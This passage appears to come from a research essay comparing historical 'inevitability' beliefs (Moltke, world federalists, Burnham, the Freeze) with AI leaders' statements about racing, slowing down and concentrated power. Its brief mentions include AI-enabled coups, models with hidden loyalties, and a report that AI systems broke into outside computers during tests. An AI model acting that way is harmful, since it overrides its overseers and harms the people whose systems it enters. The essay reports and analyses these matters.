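Some of Germany's military leaders thought war was inevitable, and this belief made them want to fight sooner. On 8 December 1912, during a crisis in the Balkans, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his senior commanders. According to the diary of an admiral who was there, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the army's general staff, called war unavoidable and said the sooner it came the better. Admiral Tirpitz disagreed about the timing and asked for a delay of a year and a half so that the navy could prepare.

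Moltke wanted to fight soon because Russia was rebuilding its army and extending its railways towards the German border, and he expected Germany's chances to get worse every year. In the worked model of AI unification, a deadline made prevention urgent, but it made fighting urgent for Moltke because he assumed that war would come anyway. Starting the war therefore seemed to do little extra harm.

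Historians disagree about how much this belief contributed to the First World War. Fritz Fischer treated the 1912 meeting as evidence that Germany's leaders had already decided on war and were choosing when to start it. His critics replied that few practical preparations followed, and that in July 1914 the civilian leaders gambled on a limited war in the Balkans. Generals who wanted a bigger army also had a motive to call war certain. Even so, the belief removed one of the strongest arguments for restraint, which was that patience might preserve the peace. A government that was sure a rival would soon build a dominant AI could reason as Moltke did and try to sabotage the rival's data centres before losing its own advantage.

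### World government or final war

After the Second World War, a large American movement wanted the world to unify and believed it would. Its members proposed a world federation in which nations would keep their own governments but give a common government control over war. Of these cases, this is the closest to a forecast of AI unification, because it concerned whether a single authority would end the rivalry between independent powers.

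In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), Emery Reves argued that wars happen wherever sovereign powers come into contact without a law above them. The book became an immense success only after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to The Spectator's *The Scapegoat* (1947). In *One World or None* (1946), a short book from the Federation of American Scientists, Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists explained what atomic weapons could do and why no defence would stop them. Einstein had already told an interviewer that "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable," according to Citizens for Global Solutions' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

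Einstein's statement was conditional. He said war was certain if sovereign nations kept their power, and he hoped to persuade them to give it up. Many federalists went further and expected to succeed. In *The United World Federalists*, a history of the main American organisation, Yoder found that the group believed success was inevitable because every other option seemed to be closing. In a 1943 speech that anticipated most of the group's arguments, Denna Fleming said the world was moving towards federation because millions of people were learning that the nation state could no longer protect them.

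That inference was weak because people may desperately need something and still not get it, as the federalists' critic James Burnham pointed out. He compared their reasoning to expecting an alcoholic to stop drinking because someone has told him alcohol is bad for him.

The federalists stayed active despite their confidence. Five of the world-government groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, according to Yoder (PeaceVoice counts six). Membership rose from about 18,000 at the merger to 45,000 in 1949, in 720 local chapters. The organisation announced a $550,000 expansion programme and filled Madison Square Garden with 8,000 people. Connecticut voters backed its position in a referendum by 130,548 to 11,467. According to PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022), 23 state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of a world federal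 government. More than 20 senators and 100 members of the House sponsored a resolution to make world federation a goal of American foreign policy.

Belief in certain success may have done more harm to an earlier generation. Several American groups campaigned for a world federation or a league of nations in the years around the First World War, but they kept splitting over the details. The historian Warren Kuehl, whom Yoder quotes, suggested that they may have been so sure of winning that they thought a lasting alliance unnecessary. Certainty of success therefore carries a different danger from despair, which is that people can neglect the work of holding a coalition together.

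Support for the idea was always much broader than membership. Inkstick's *HG Wells and the War to End War* reports that a 1947 Gallup poll found 56 per cent of Americans in favour of strengthening the United Nations, while the federalists had nearly 50,000 members. That is less than one member for every 1,000 adults who agreed. Most of those adults had other priorities, and answering a poll did not commit them to doing anything.

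### Burnham and the case for an American empire

Burnham, a former Marxist who had taught philosophy at New York University, agreed with the federalists that the world would soon need a single authority over atomic weapons, but he drew a very different conclusion. In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) argued that if two powers had atomic weapons, the leaders of each would fear an attack at any moment and feel compelled to strike first. He compared this to a grenade with the pin pulled. He thought only an absolute monopoly would remove the fear, and that any solution had to come within about ten years.

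Burnham then argued that a United Nations commission could not hold the monopoly, because its members would remain sovereign and control would stay divided among them. He thought a voluntary world government would be the best solution but was impossible in the time available. Governments need courts, police and armies, as well as subjects who share enough ideas to accept their authority. Hardly any separate communities in history had united by free choice. The Greek city-states failed to unite even though they shared a language and culture and faced conquest by Macedonia and then Rome.

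The federalists' favourite precedent was the union of the thirteen American colonies. Burnham replied that the colonies had already shared a language and fought a war against a common enemy, that the drafters of the constitution had exceeded their instructions, and that it took a civil war to settle the question of union.

This left a world empire, which one state would set up at least partly by force or the threat of it. Only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to try, and Burnham was sure that someone would try. He told believers in a free world government that if they were serious, they had to accept the prospect of empire, since it was the only way to get there.

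This changed the federalists' aim from uniting the world by consent to making sure the right side united it. The biography *James Burnham* describes the empire Burnham wanted as fairly loose, with the United States leading other countries without requiring them to copy its institutions. But he also wanted the United States to keep its monopoly on atomic weapons. In case of war, he sketched an opening attack on Moscow, the Caucasian oil fields and a dozen or more other Soviet-controlled targets.

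His book was a bestseller, and *Life* magazine printed a 13-page condensation. The book came out in March 1947, the same week that President Truman promised to support Greece and Turkey against communism, so it cannot have prompted that policy, though Truman's press secretary said he had recommended it to the president. George Kennan, the diplomat who became known for the policy of containing the Soviet Union, admired Burnham's analysis of communism but disagreed with him about how aggressively to act on it. The biography concludes that the book shaped opinion both inside and outside Washington.

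Burnham's central prediction did not come true. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing an atomic bomb in August 1949, and neither power attacked the other with nuclear weapons. Burnham had dismissed as "foolish commentators" those who thought fear of retaliation would be the best deterrent. His picture of two leaders forced to strike first resembles the models in which AI developers feel forced to race. It left out the possibility that leaders would judge waiting to be less dangerous, as both sides did for the rest of the Cold War.

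### Orwell on mistaking trends for destiny

George Orwell had already identified a pattern in Burnham's forecasts. An earlier book, *The Managerial Revolution*, which Burnham wrote in 1940, predicted that managers would replace capitalists everywhere and that a few great super-states would divide the world. Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), compared the dates of Burnham's predictions with the news at the time:

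| When Burnham wrote | What was happening | What he predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany had conquered much of Europe | Germany was bound to win the war |
| Late 1941 | German troops were on the outskirts of Moscow | The Soviet Union was breaking apart |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union had just made a new treaty with Japan | It would help Japan avoid total defeat |
| Winter 1944–45 | Soviet troops were advancing quickly in eastern Europe | It would conquer all of Eurasia |

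Within five years, Burnham predicted both that Germany would dominate Russia and that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell observed that each time, Burnham was predicting "a continuation of the thing that is happening". Orwell thought this way of thinking also made people expect change too quickly, because they forgot how much of the old world survives in the new.

Orwell agreed with Burnham that the world had almost certainly been drifting towards rule by small elites for 50 years, as industry became more concentrated and small countries became more helpless. But he objected that Burnham treated the drift as something that people could guide but must not fight. Someone can similarly accept that AI development is becoming more concentrated without concluding that the process will run to its end.

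Orwell's explanation of the mistake is less convincing than his evidence for it. He attributed it to cowardice and the worship of power, which he saw in Burnham, but many people extrapolate a trend without admiring where it leads. Burnham's tone is also hard to judge, and his biographer thinks parts of "Lenin's Heir", the essay predicting Soviet conquest, may have been exaggerated or sardonic. Orwell claimed that intelligent English people had been more likely than others to expect defeat in 1940, but he asked readers to imagine a poll showing this rather than citing a real one.

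Orwell himself forecast that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, and it collapsed 45 years later. But he also wrote that if the regime's policies of the previous 15 years continued, they could only lead to an atomic war.

His method of checking dates is easy to apply to AI. If a forecaster names one company as the certain winner while it leads, then names another when that one takes the lead, the forecasts are probably following the news. A forecaster who has kept predicting unification through several changes of leader might still be wrong, but isn't just following the news.

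### Why the federalists faded

The United World Federalists still had about 40,000 members in 1951. Within five years they had 17,000, and their income had fallen from over $180,000 to about $65,000.

The most obvious explanation is the Cold War. A world federation needed the Soviet Union to join, but Moscow radio called Cord Meyer, the movement's first president, the fig leaf of American imperialism. In 1950, the year the Korean War began, patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the federalists were subversive. State legislatures withdrew their resolutions one after another. American Foreign Relations' *Internationalism* says that the Cold War made the federalists irrelevant. Culture of Peace says that anti-communism also virtually destroyed the wider peace movement in the 1950s.

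Yoder blames the federalists too. They had argued that nationalism was the basic threat to humanity, but when nationalists attacked them, they tried to prove their patriotism. Their president denied that the organisation admitted communists. In 1950 its assembly reaffirmed that a federation had to be open to every country, but in 1951 it accepted a partial one if the Soviet Union stayed out. Meyer joined the CIA. Yoder concludes that the federalists "could never quite believe they were right". They called anything less than federation suicidal but settled for support of the United Nations.

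Some critics had always preferred a smaller union. Clarence Streit wanted the democracies around the North Atlantic to unite first. The Harvard Crimson (1955) reported that disagreement over this had already forced the organisation Federal Union to virtually disband in 1945. Federalists who insisted on a universal body replied that an alliance of democracies would make a war between two blocs more likely.

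The dates favour the external explanation, because the big losses followed the attacks. Yoder's account is still useful, because the organisation might have kept more members if it had defended its original case. Norman Cousins, who led it in the early 1950s, later said it had been strongest when its message was purest. Yoder admits that nobody can document what would have happened otherwise.

The forecast's deadline had also passed. *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy*, published ten years after Reves's book, recalled early warnings that the world would "federate or disintegrate" within a few years, but it had done neither. A deadline can rouse people, but once it passes without a catastrophe, campaigners have to explain why anyone should believe the next one. Campaigners who say that AI will unify within five years unless governments act will face the same problem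 if the five years pass without it, even if the danger is real and only their date was wrong.

None of this looks like fatalism. The federalists lost confidence that they would win. A chapter head later recalled that, in the euphoria after the war, many had thought world government was imminent. Nobody recorded whether losing hope caused members to leave or came afterward.

### Forecasts with an "unless"

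In December 1960 the English novelist and physicist C. P. Snow described to American scientists a choice between a risk and a certainty. Restricting nuclear weapons, beginning with a ban on tests, carried some risk. Without an agreement on tests, he said, the arms race would accelerate, more countries would join it, and some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years at most. He said a sane person facing that choice does not hesitate. People often quote his prediction as a confident prophecy that failed, but he made it only for the case where there was no agreement on tests.

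In March 1963, President Kennedy attached a similar condition to his forecast of nuclear proliferation. He said he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975.

Governments did act to limit nuclear weapons. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and some American officials considered letting friendly countries such as India or Japan have nuclear weapons to balance it. That would have been redirection, from stopping the spread to arranging it in America's favour. President Johnson's committee on the question, led by the former deputy secretary of defence Roswell Gilpatric, rejected the idea in January 1965 and recommended a much stronger effort to stop the spread.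 In 1968 countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and the five that had tested them promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons it did not acknowledge. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy's figures therefore turned out far too high, as one would expect if his conditional warning worked or if it was exaggerated from the start.

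The treaty may deserve only part of the credit. Sweden gave up its weapons programme largely for its own reasons, and the United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan and pressed others, including South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon their plans. Some countries Kennedy had in mind may never have wanted a bomb badly enough to pay for one. Snow's forecast is harder to defend. The 1963 treaty met only part of his condition, the two main arsenals kept growing through the 1960s, and more countries got the bomb, but no country used one in war. He seems to have been wrong to call disaster certain if his condition was not met.

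The warnings still show that people who expect something close to the worst can work to stop it. Kennedy led a government that could offer treaties and protection and make threats, so his own effort might change the outcome a good deal. A nurse in Lisbon who hears that AI will unify "unless we are successful" has to ask whether "we" includes her.

### The Freeze

Twenty years later a campaign gave ordinary citizens something to do about nuclear weapons. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying these weapons. Supporters called this the Freeze. Relations between the two countries were deteriorating, and some members of President Reagan's administration had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

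In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one later that year. The movement shrank after Reagan's re-election in 1984. In 1987 it merged with SANE, an older peace group that the United World Federalists had once discussed joining.

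The Freeze campaign's message was frightening but conditional. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) described how a nuclear war might end the human species, but presented this as something people could still choose to prevent. This fits surveys from the 1980s, in which activists thought war was preventable. The Freeze also demanded much less than a world government. Voters could understand it at once, and both sides could stop at the same time without giving up any sovereignty. The size of the demand may explain the difference in turnout between 1949 and 1982 better than how likely people thought war was.

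Historians disagree about what the Freeze achieved. Lawrence Wittner, who has written a long history of the movement against the bomb, gives protest much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control and for the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, or the pressure of American military spending. The mass campaign had ended before the treaty was signed.

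### What famous cases leave out

These episodes are famous because large numbers of people acted. Suppose 100 groups come to believe some outcome is inevitable. Ninety stop meeting within a year, and ten grow large enough to attract historians. Anyone who studies only those ten will conclude that the belief energises people. Plekhanov's examples of the Puritans and early Muslims have the same defect as evidence.

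Historians also judge these cases knowing how they ended. Broué complains that writers who look for the roots of the split between socialists and communists treat it as foreseeable, though few socialists wanted it before 1914. Similarly, because the revolution did not come, historians can easily describe German socialists as having waited for it. If the party had taken power in 1912, the same newspapers and burial societies would look like careful preparation.

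Most of the surviving evidence about belief comes from leaders such as Kautsky, Meyer and Burnham, who wrote down what they thought was inevitable. Nobody asked the SPD's million members whether they expected capitalism to collapse or had joined for the insurance and the athletic club. Even local officers may never have thought about the opening paragraphs of the party's programme.

The cases are also poor matches for someone who dreads AI unification and believes it is coming. The socialists and federalists wanted what they expected. Snow, Kennedy and the Freeze campaigners feared what they expected but thought people could still stop it. Moltke thought war was certain and wanted it sooner rather than later. None of the cases involves a large group that expected to lose whatever it did and left a record of how it spent the following years. Handloom weavers facing factories or small shopkeepers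 facing department stores might come closer, if their letters and guild minutes show what they expected.

A fairer sample would start with the forecasts instead of the movements. A historian could collect every prediction of an "inevitable" merger, war or social change that one newspaper printed over ten years, before looking up what happened. The historian could then trace the organisations that opposed each predicted outcome. Most of these organisations would be obscure, and some would have closed within months.

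## What people who expect AI consolidation have done

Since 2015, company founders, politicians and campaigners have made dated statements about AI, some of them in private emails that a lawsuit made public. We can compare these statements with what they did next. Most expected powerful AI, or a race that one side would win. Few said outright that AI would unify, so their conduct is only indirect evidence about how that belief affects people.

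### Building it first

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the files of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and its staff would earn start-up pay. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI opened that December.

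In his first three sentences, Altman considered preventing AI, dismissed the idea, and moved on to who should build it, which is a clear case of redirection. He assumed only that somebody would develop AI, not that one AI would win. To get from that assumption to a race, he also had to believe that being first matters a great deal, and he gave no argument for that.

Altman's plans for regulation changed as well. In the May email he promised to support all regulation "aggressively". By 24 June, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the new lab was under way. He expected more people to support the letter by then, and he may have been right, but a campaigner with no lab to launch would have had less reason to wait.

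The emails cannot show that the belief caused the plan. Altman's job was funding start-ups, and he proposed something very like one, so he might have done the same even if he had thought governments could stop AI.

OpenAI's founders were also afraid of something close to a singleton. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. Musk wrote on 22 February 2016 (the date given by Internal Tech Emails) that Google's AI lab DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Tom's Hardware quotes his reason as DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was a rival's hostile description, but it suggests that Musk was racing partly to stop anyone from winning outright.

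The same fear soon divided the founders. On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure of a proposed new company could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and said it made no sense to create a post that would let him become the dictator. Musk answered that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying. By their own account, Sutskever and Brockman had been close to signing the deal, less than two years after founding a lab to keep another man from controlling AI.

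### Whether this produced more competitors

Some people who worried about who would control AI responded by starting another company to build it. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, after offering to lead the organisation and being turned down. In July 2023 he launched xAI, which he called "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

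The reasoning in Altman's email led to more competitors, which by a simple count moved the industry away from unification. It probably also made the race faster and, if the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is right, more dangerous. Each new company also made it more likely that others would build AI if any one company held back. When Amodei wrote in 2026 that if one company did not build powerful AI others would do so "nearly as fast", he was describing an industry that people had partly built by acting on that belief.

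AI companies are also less independent than one might assume from their number. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, which AI developers depend on. Large cloud companies also own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Five developers may be easier to merge if they rent their computing from three companies that also own shares in them than if they own their machines.

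Nobody can say how many of these companies would exist if Altman had believed that AI could be stopped, since DeepMind's successes and investors' money would have attracted other founders. It is also too early to judge the result, because an industry can gain competitors for ten years and then lose most of them within two years.

### Calling AI unstoppable in 2026

Altman's 2015 argument, that someone other than Google should get to powerful AI first, was still in use a decade later. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, describes Anthropic's existence as a bet. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have developers focused on safety at the front than leave that position to less careful ones.

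Amodei gave the longest version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, another would take its place, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with those countries. He thought the creation of powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor.

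Yet in the same essay Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The two positions are consistent because he thought that AI was certain but its consequences were open, and he directed his effort at the consequences. He wanted to deny advanced chips to autocracies, which would give democracies a lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. He also warned that AI could help a government or a few rich people dominate everyone else. Like Burnham, he wanted the right side to stay ahead, but he relied on export controls instead of the threat of war.

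On 13 September 2026, a journalist asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins", and argued that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). That is close to a forecast of a single winner, and he used it as a reason not to slow down.

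### A change of mind in eight months

By the time Trump spoke, Amodei had changed his position. On 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

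Others in the industry had been moving in the same direction for months. In early June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause together (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a message in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's essay.

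In less than a year, the people best placed to judge whether AI could be slowed went from calling a slowdown untenable to calling it necessary. China had not agreed to anything in the meantime. According to Amodei, the main change was how dangerous the present speed looked. This fits the worked model, in which people who value prevention more will attempt it at worse odds. It also suggests that people who said "nobody can slow this down" partly meant "we do not expect the others to slow down".

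Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that saw the need to slow down but could not risk doing it alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by racing even if all the others stopped. Roussel and colleagues modelled a more hopeful case, in which each company would gladly stop if the others did and the obstacle is a lack of trust. The endorsements of 12 September look more like this second case, if the executives meant them.

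There are reasons to doubt that they did, or at least that it mattered. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that holds its rivals in place, but that does not explain why Altman and Musk, who were behind, also welcomed the idea. Still, endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody delays a model. In late November, Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, still described the AI companies as racing towards AI that improves itself.

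A slowdown also would not necessarily prevent unification. If governments allowed only the existing companies to build the most advanced AI, on an agreed timetable, no new company could start building it.

### Organizing against concentrated power

Some people think AI power will probably become concentrated on the present course, and work against it for that reason. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, urged engineers to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as secure software and defences against pandemics. If attack is difficult, small groups can stay independent and have less need for a powerful protector.

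In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers and officials to obey, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems that can fight and administer no longer needs their consent. They recommended that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and keep a few people from having sole access to the most powerful ones.

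In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions could drift away from what people want without a coup or anyone planning it. That could happen even if many rival AI systems survived, so preventing unification would not be enough to avoid it.

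Other advocates of fragmented power draw a comparison with the body, which survives the loss of any one cell and has an immune system to stop cells that grow out of control. They want a society of AI systems that police one another, but admit that a single AI strong enough to stop every other AI from gaining power would already have the power they fear. Campaigners for a slowdown have a similar problem. A plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed on 9 July recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, partly to limit the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies. Whoever verified it would need authority over developers everywhere, roughly what the world federalists asked for.

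These writers behave as the urgency prediction would suggest. They call a bad outcome likely but avoidable, then spend years trying to prevent it. But their behavior doesn't show how the forecast affects ordinary listeners. People who write long reports on preventing coups are unusually confident that reports can help, and nobody knows how many people read the same arguments and did nothing.

Companies also say they oppose concentration. In April 2026, after a man firebombed his house, Altman compared the industry to a struggle over a ring of power and wrote that the answer was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". The Decoder, which quotes the post, reported that fear of human extinction probably drove the attacker.

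In the same post, Altman appealed to the democratic process. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, but noted that OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for the developers of the most advanced AI, which the governor then vetoed. If feeling able to win by legal means keeps people peaceful, defeating bills they support could make violence more likely, a risk the companies' lobbyists may not have considered.

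In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) announced on 20 August 2026 a small team at OpenAI that would ask how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. The team starts from the assumption that society will have to change around AI.

### Looking for people who gave up

No campaigner, official or researcher appears to have said publicly that they stopped resisting AI unification because it seemed inevitable. Tran writes that anxiety about AI, "if left unchecked, leads to paralysis", but gives no example of anyone it has paralysed.

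Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, the best-known departure of 2026, was an act of resistance. He had worked on training AI models there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. The posts drew more than 170 million views and helped set off the argument that Amodei joined four days later. Counting only AI company staff would show that Coxon left the field but miss the effect of his posts.

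A different kind of resignation turned up in November. Teslo describes an interview in which a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team calmly predicted that AI would leave almost everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on the state. He agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI, and said he would not meet them. He kept working in the industry even though he expected it to produce an outcome most people would hate. The interview is not enough to tell whether he thinks his work on safeguards improves the terms, in which case he has redirected his effort, or sees no point in objecting.

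The absence of public accounts from people who gave up resisting is weak evidence that giving up is rare. A woman who writes to her MP about AI for two years and then decides it is hopeless usually stops opening the newsletter rather than publishing an essay about it. Campaign groups could ask their lapsed members, but they have some reason not to publish the answers, since learning that others are losing hope might discourage the remaining members.

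There is better evidence that people feel trapped. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) reports a study of resistance to AI in Britain by the institute she leads at King's College London. Seventy per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI, and one distinguished between giving up AI and no longer being exposed to it. Devlin believes this powerlessness is feeding resentment of the big technology companies, which people are expressing through lawsuits, marches and letters to MPs. That sounds more like reactance than despair. But a person can find AI impossible to avoid at work and still think Parliament could regulate it, so the 70 per cent are not necessarily fatalists.

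### Who benefits from the word "inevitable"

Devlin objects to technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society must adapt. She thinks it hides the people who decide and makes a choice look like a fact. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (7 October 2026), Philip Ball blames the industry for presenting technical progress as something like a law of nature, and journalists for letting people in the industry define the debate.

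Westervelt (2026) makes the most direct accusation in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, writing that in her experience people who call something inevitable often have "a vested interest in making this true". A climate journalist, she has heard people say this of nuclear war, climate change and now an AI takeover. Her example is the plan to let the world warm past 1.5 degrees and cool it later by removing carbon dioxide from the air, with technology that has never worked at the necessary scale. She is angrier with moderates, who admit that a crisis is real but decline to act, and she suspects they expect to be spared.

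Amodei's company gains if people believe that others would build AI anyway. That is a reason to check the claim, but the claim may still be true. The critics have a stronger argument when they ask what "inevitable" leaves out. Even if AI is inevitable, that doesn't settle how many companies will build it, who will own them, or whether a county must grant planning permission.

Calling AI "inevitable" also may not help the industry in the way its critics think. If the aim is to make the public give up, it has not been working well. It may do more to persuade investors, engineers and governments that they have to take part. An engineer who thinks AI is coming regardless has a reason to take the job, and Altman's 2015 email shows that reasoning rather than despair.

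The industry does not seem to have replied to Westervelt or Devlin. The closest thing to a reply came earlier, on 8 June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that a future in which everybody benefits "will not happen automatically". They said a good future cannot be one where a few institutions control most of the capability, and called for an international organisation that could slow development when needed. Amodei had made a related point in January, when he called belief in certain doom self-fulfilling.

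In these statements, the executives are answering a different charge. They deny that a bad outcome is inevitable, while the critics deny that AI on its present scale is inevitable, so both can truthfully say they reject fatalism. Westervelt wants construction of AI infrastructure to stop altogether. Amodei considers bans on data centres a distraction and thinks opponents should try to keep AI development accountable to the public.

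Westervelt ends by urging readers to make revolution and justice "just as inevitable as a robot apocalypse", a tactic familiar from Plekhanov. She objects to claims of inevitability when they help her opponents, but is willing to use the same confidence for her own side.

### Opposition grew anyway

Opposition to AI has risen even though the public has often been told that AI is unstoppable. In 2025, a proposal in Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years failed at the last minute. Tran credits its defeat to an unlikely alliance that included progressive Democrats and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, who called the proposal a gift to Silicon Valley.

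In 2026 the argument shifted to data centres. In May, Nelder (2026) wrote in *NN#3* that people had been told they "have to accept data centers", and that they should first demand answers about what society wants. By the summer many towns were trying to block data centres, and politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects. Opposition was also rising in national polls.

Garimella (2026) has studied the backlash against AI data centres for almost a year, and in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* he attributes it mainly to leverage. AI companies need land, zoning changes and permits, and ordinary people have some control over all three. He says this is the first time in twenty years that they have controlled something the big technology companies need. He also notes that, although people often complain that data centres raise electricity bills, through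 2024 they had not done so and in some places had lowered them. If he is right, the power to refuse permits mattered much more than what people had heard about the future of AI.

In *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?*, Heer (2026) compares two writers who disagree about whether the criticism will last. Brian Merchant sees a sustained rage that goes well beyond the complaints about social media a few years ago. Andrew Sharp expects the criticism to fade, as causes based on social media often do.

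AI was also a prominent issue in the November midterm elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that wanted stricter safety rules did better than industry-funded ones. By early December members of Congress had proposed several bills, none of which has passed. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. The Sanders bill comes closest to an attempt to prevent a singleton, since an AI that no rival could threaten would very probably be superintelligent.

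None of this shows that calling AI inevitable mobilizes people. Over the same months, AI systems became much more capable, companies admitted that some systems had broken into outside computers during tests, and more people expected to lose their jobs. Any of these could have increased both the opposition and the talk of inevitability. Some of the talk may also have been a response to the opposition, since companies have more reason to say AI can't be stopped when people are trying to stop it.

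High turnout also doesn't show that talk of inevitability does no harm. If 400 people come to a hearing on a data centre, we can't tell whether another 200 would have come if the local paper had not called the project a done deal. Hearing the claim is also different from believing it, and many of the 400 may have come because they thought it was nonsense.

Local decisions could provide a fairer test. Hundreds of American counties have considered data centres. Some officials announced the project as settled, while others presented it as a proposal that still needed a vote. Researchers could compare meeting attendance, objections and lawsuits in otherwise similar counties. They would have to account for officials being more likely to call a project settled when they expect little trouble or have already signed the contract.

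Even a clear result would apply only to data centres. Most people at these hearings are worried about water, noise and electricity bills, and most of the national debate concerns jobs and safety. A farmer who blocks a data centre to protect her well is not trying to stop AI from unifying. She could accidentally help it along, because if permits become hard to get, companies that already have data centres will be safer from new competitors.
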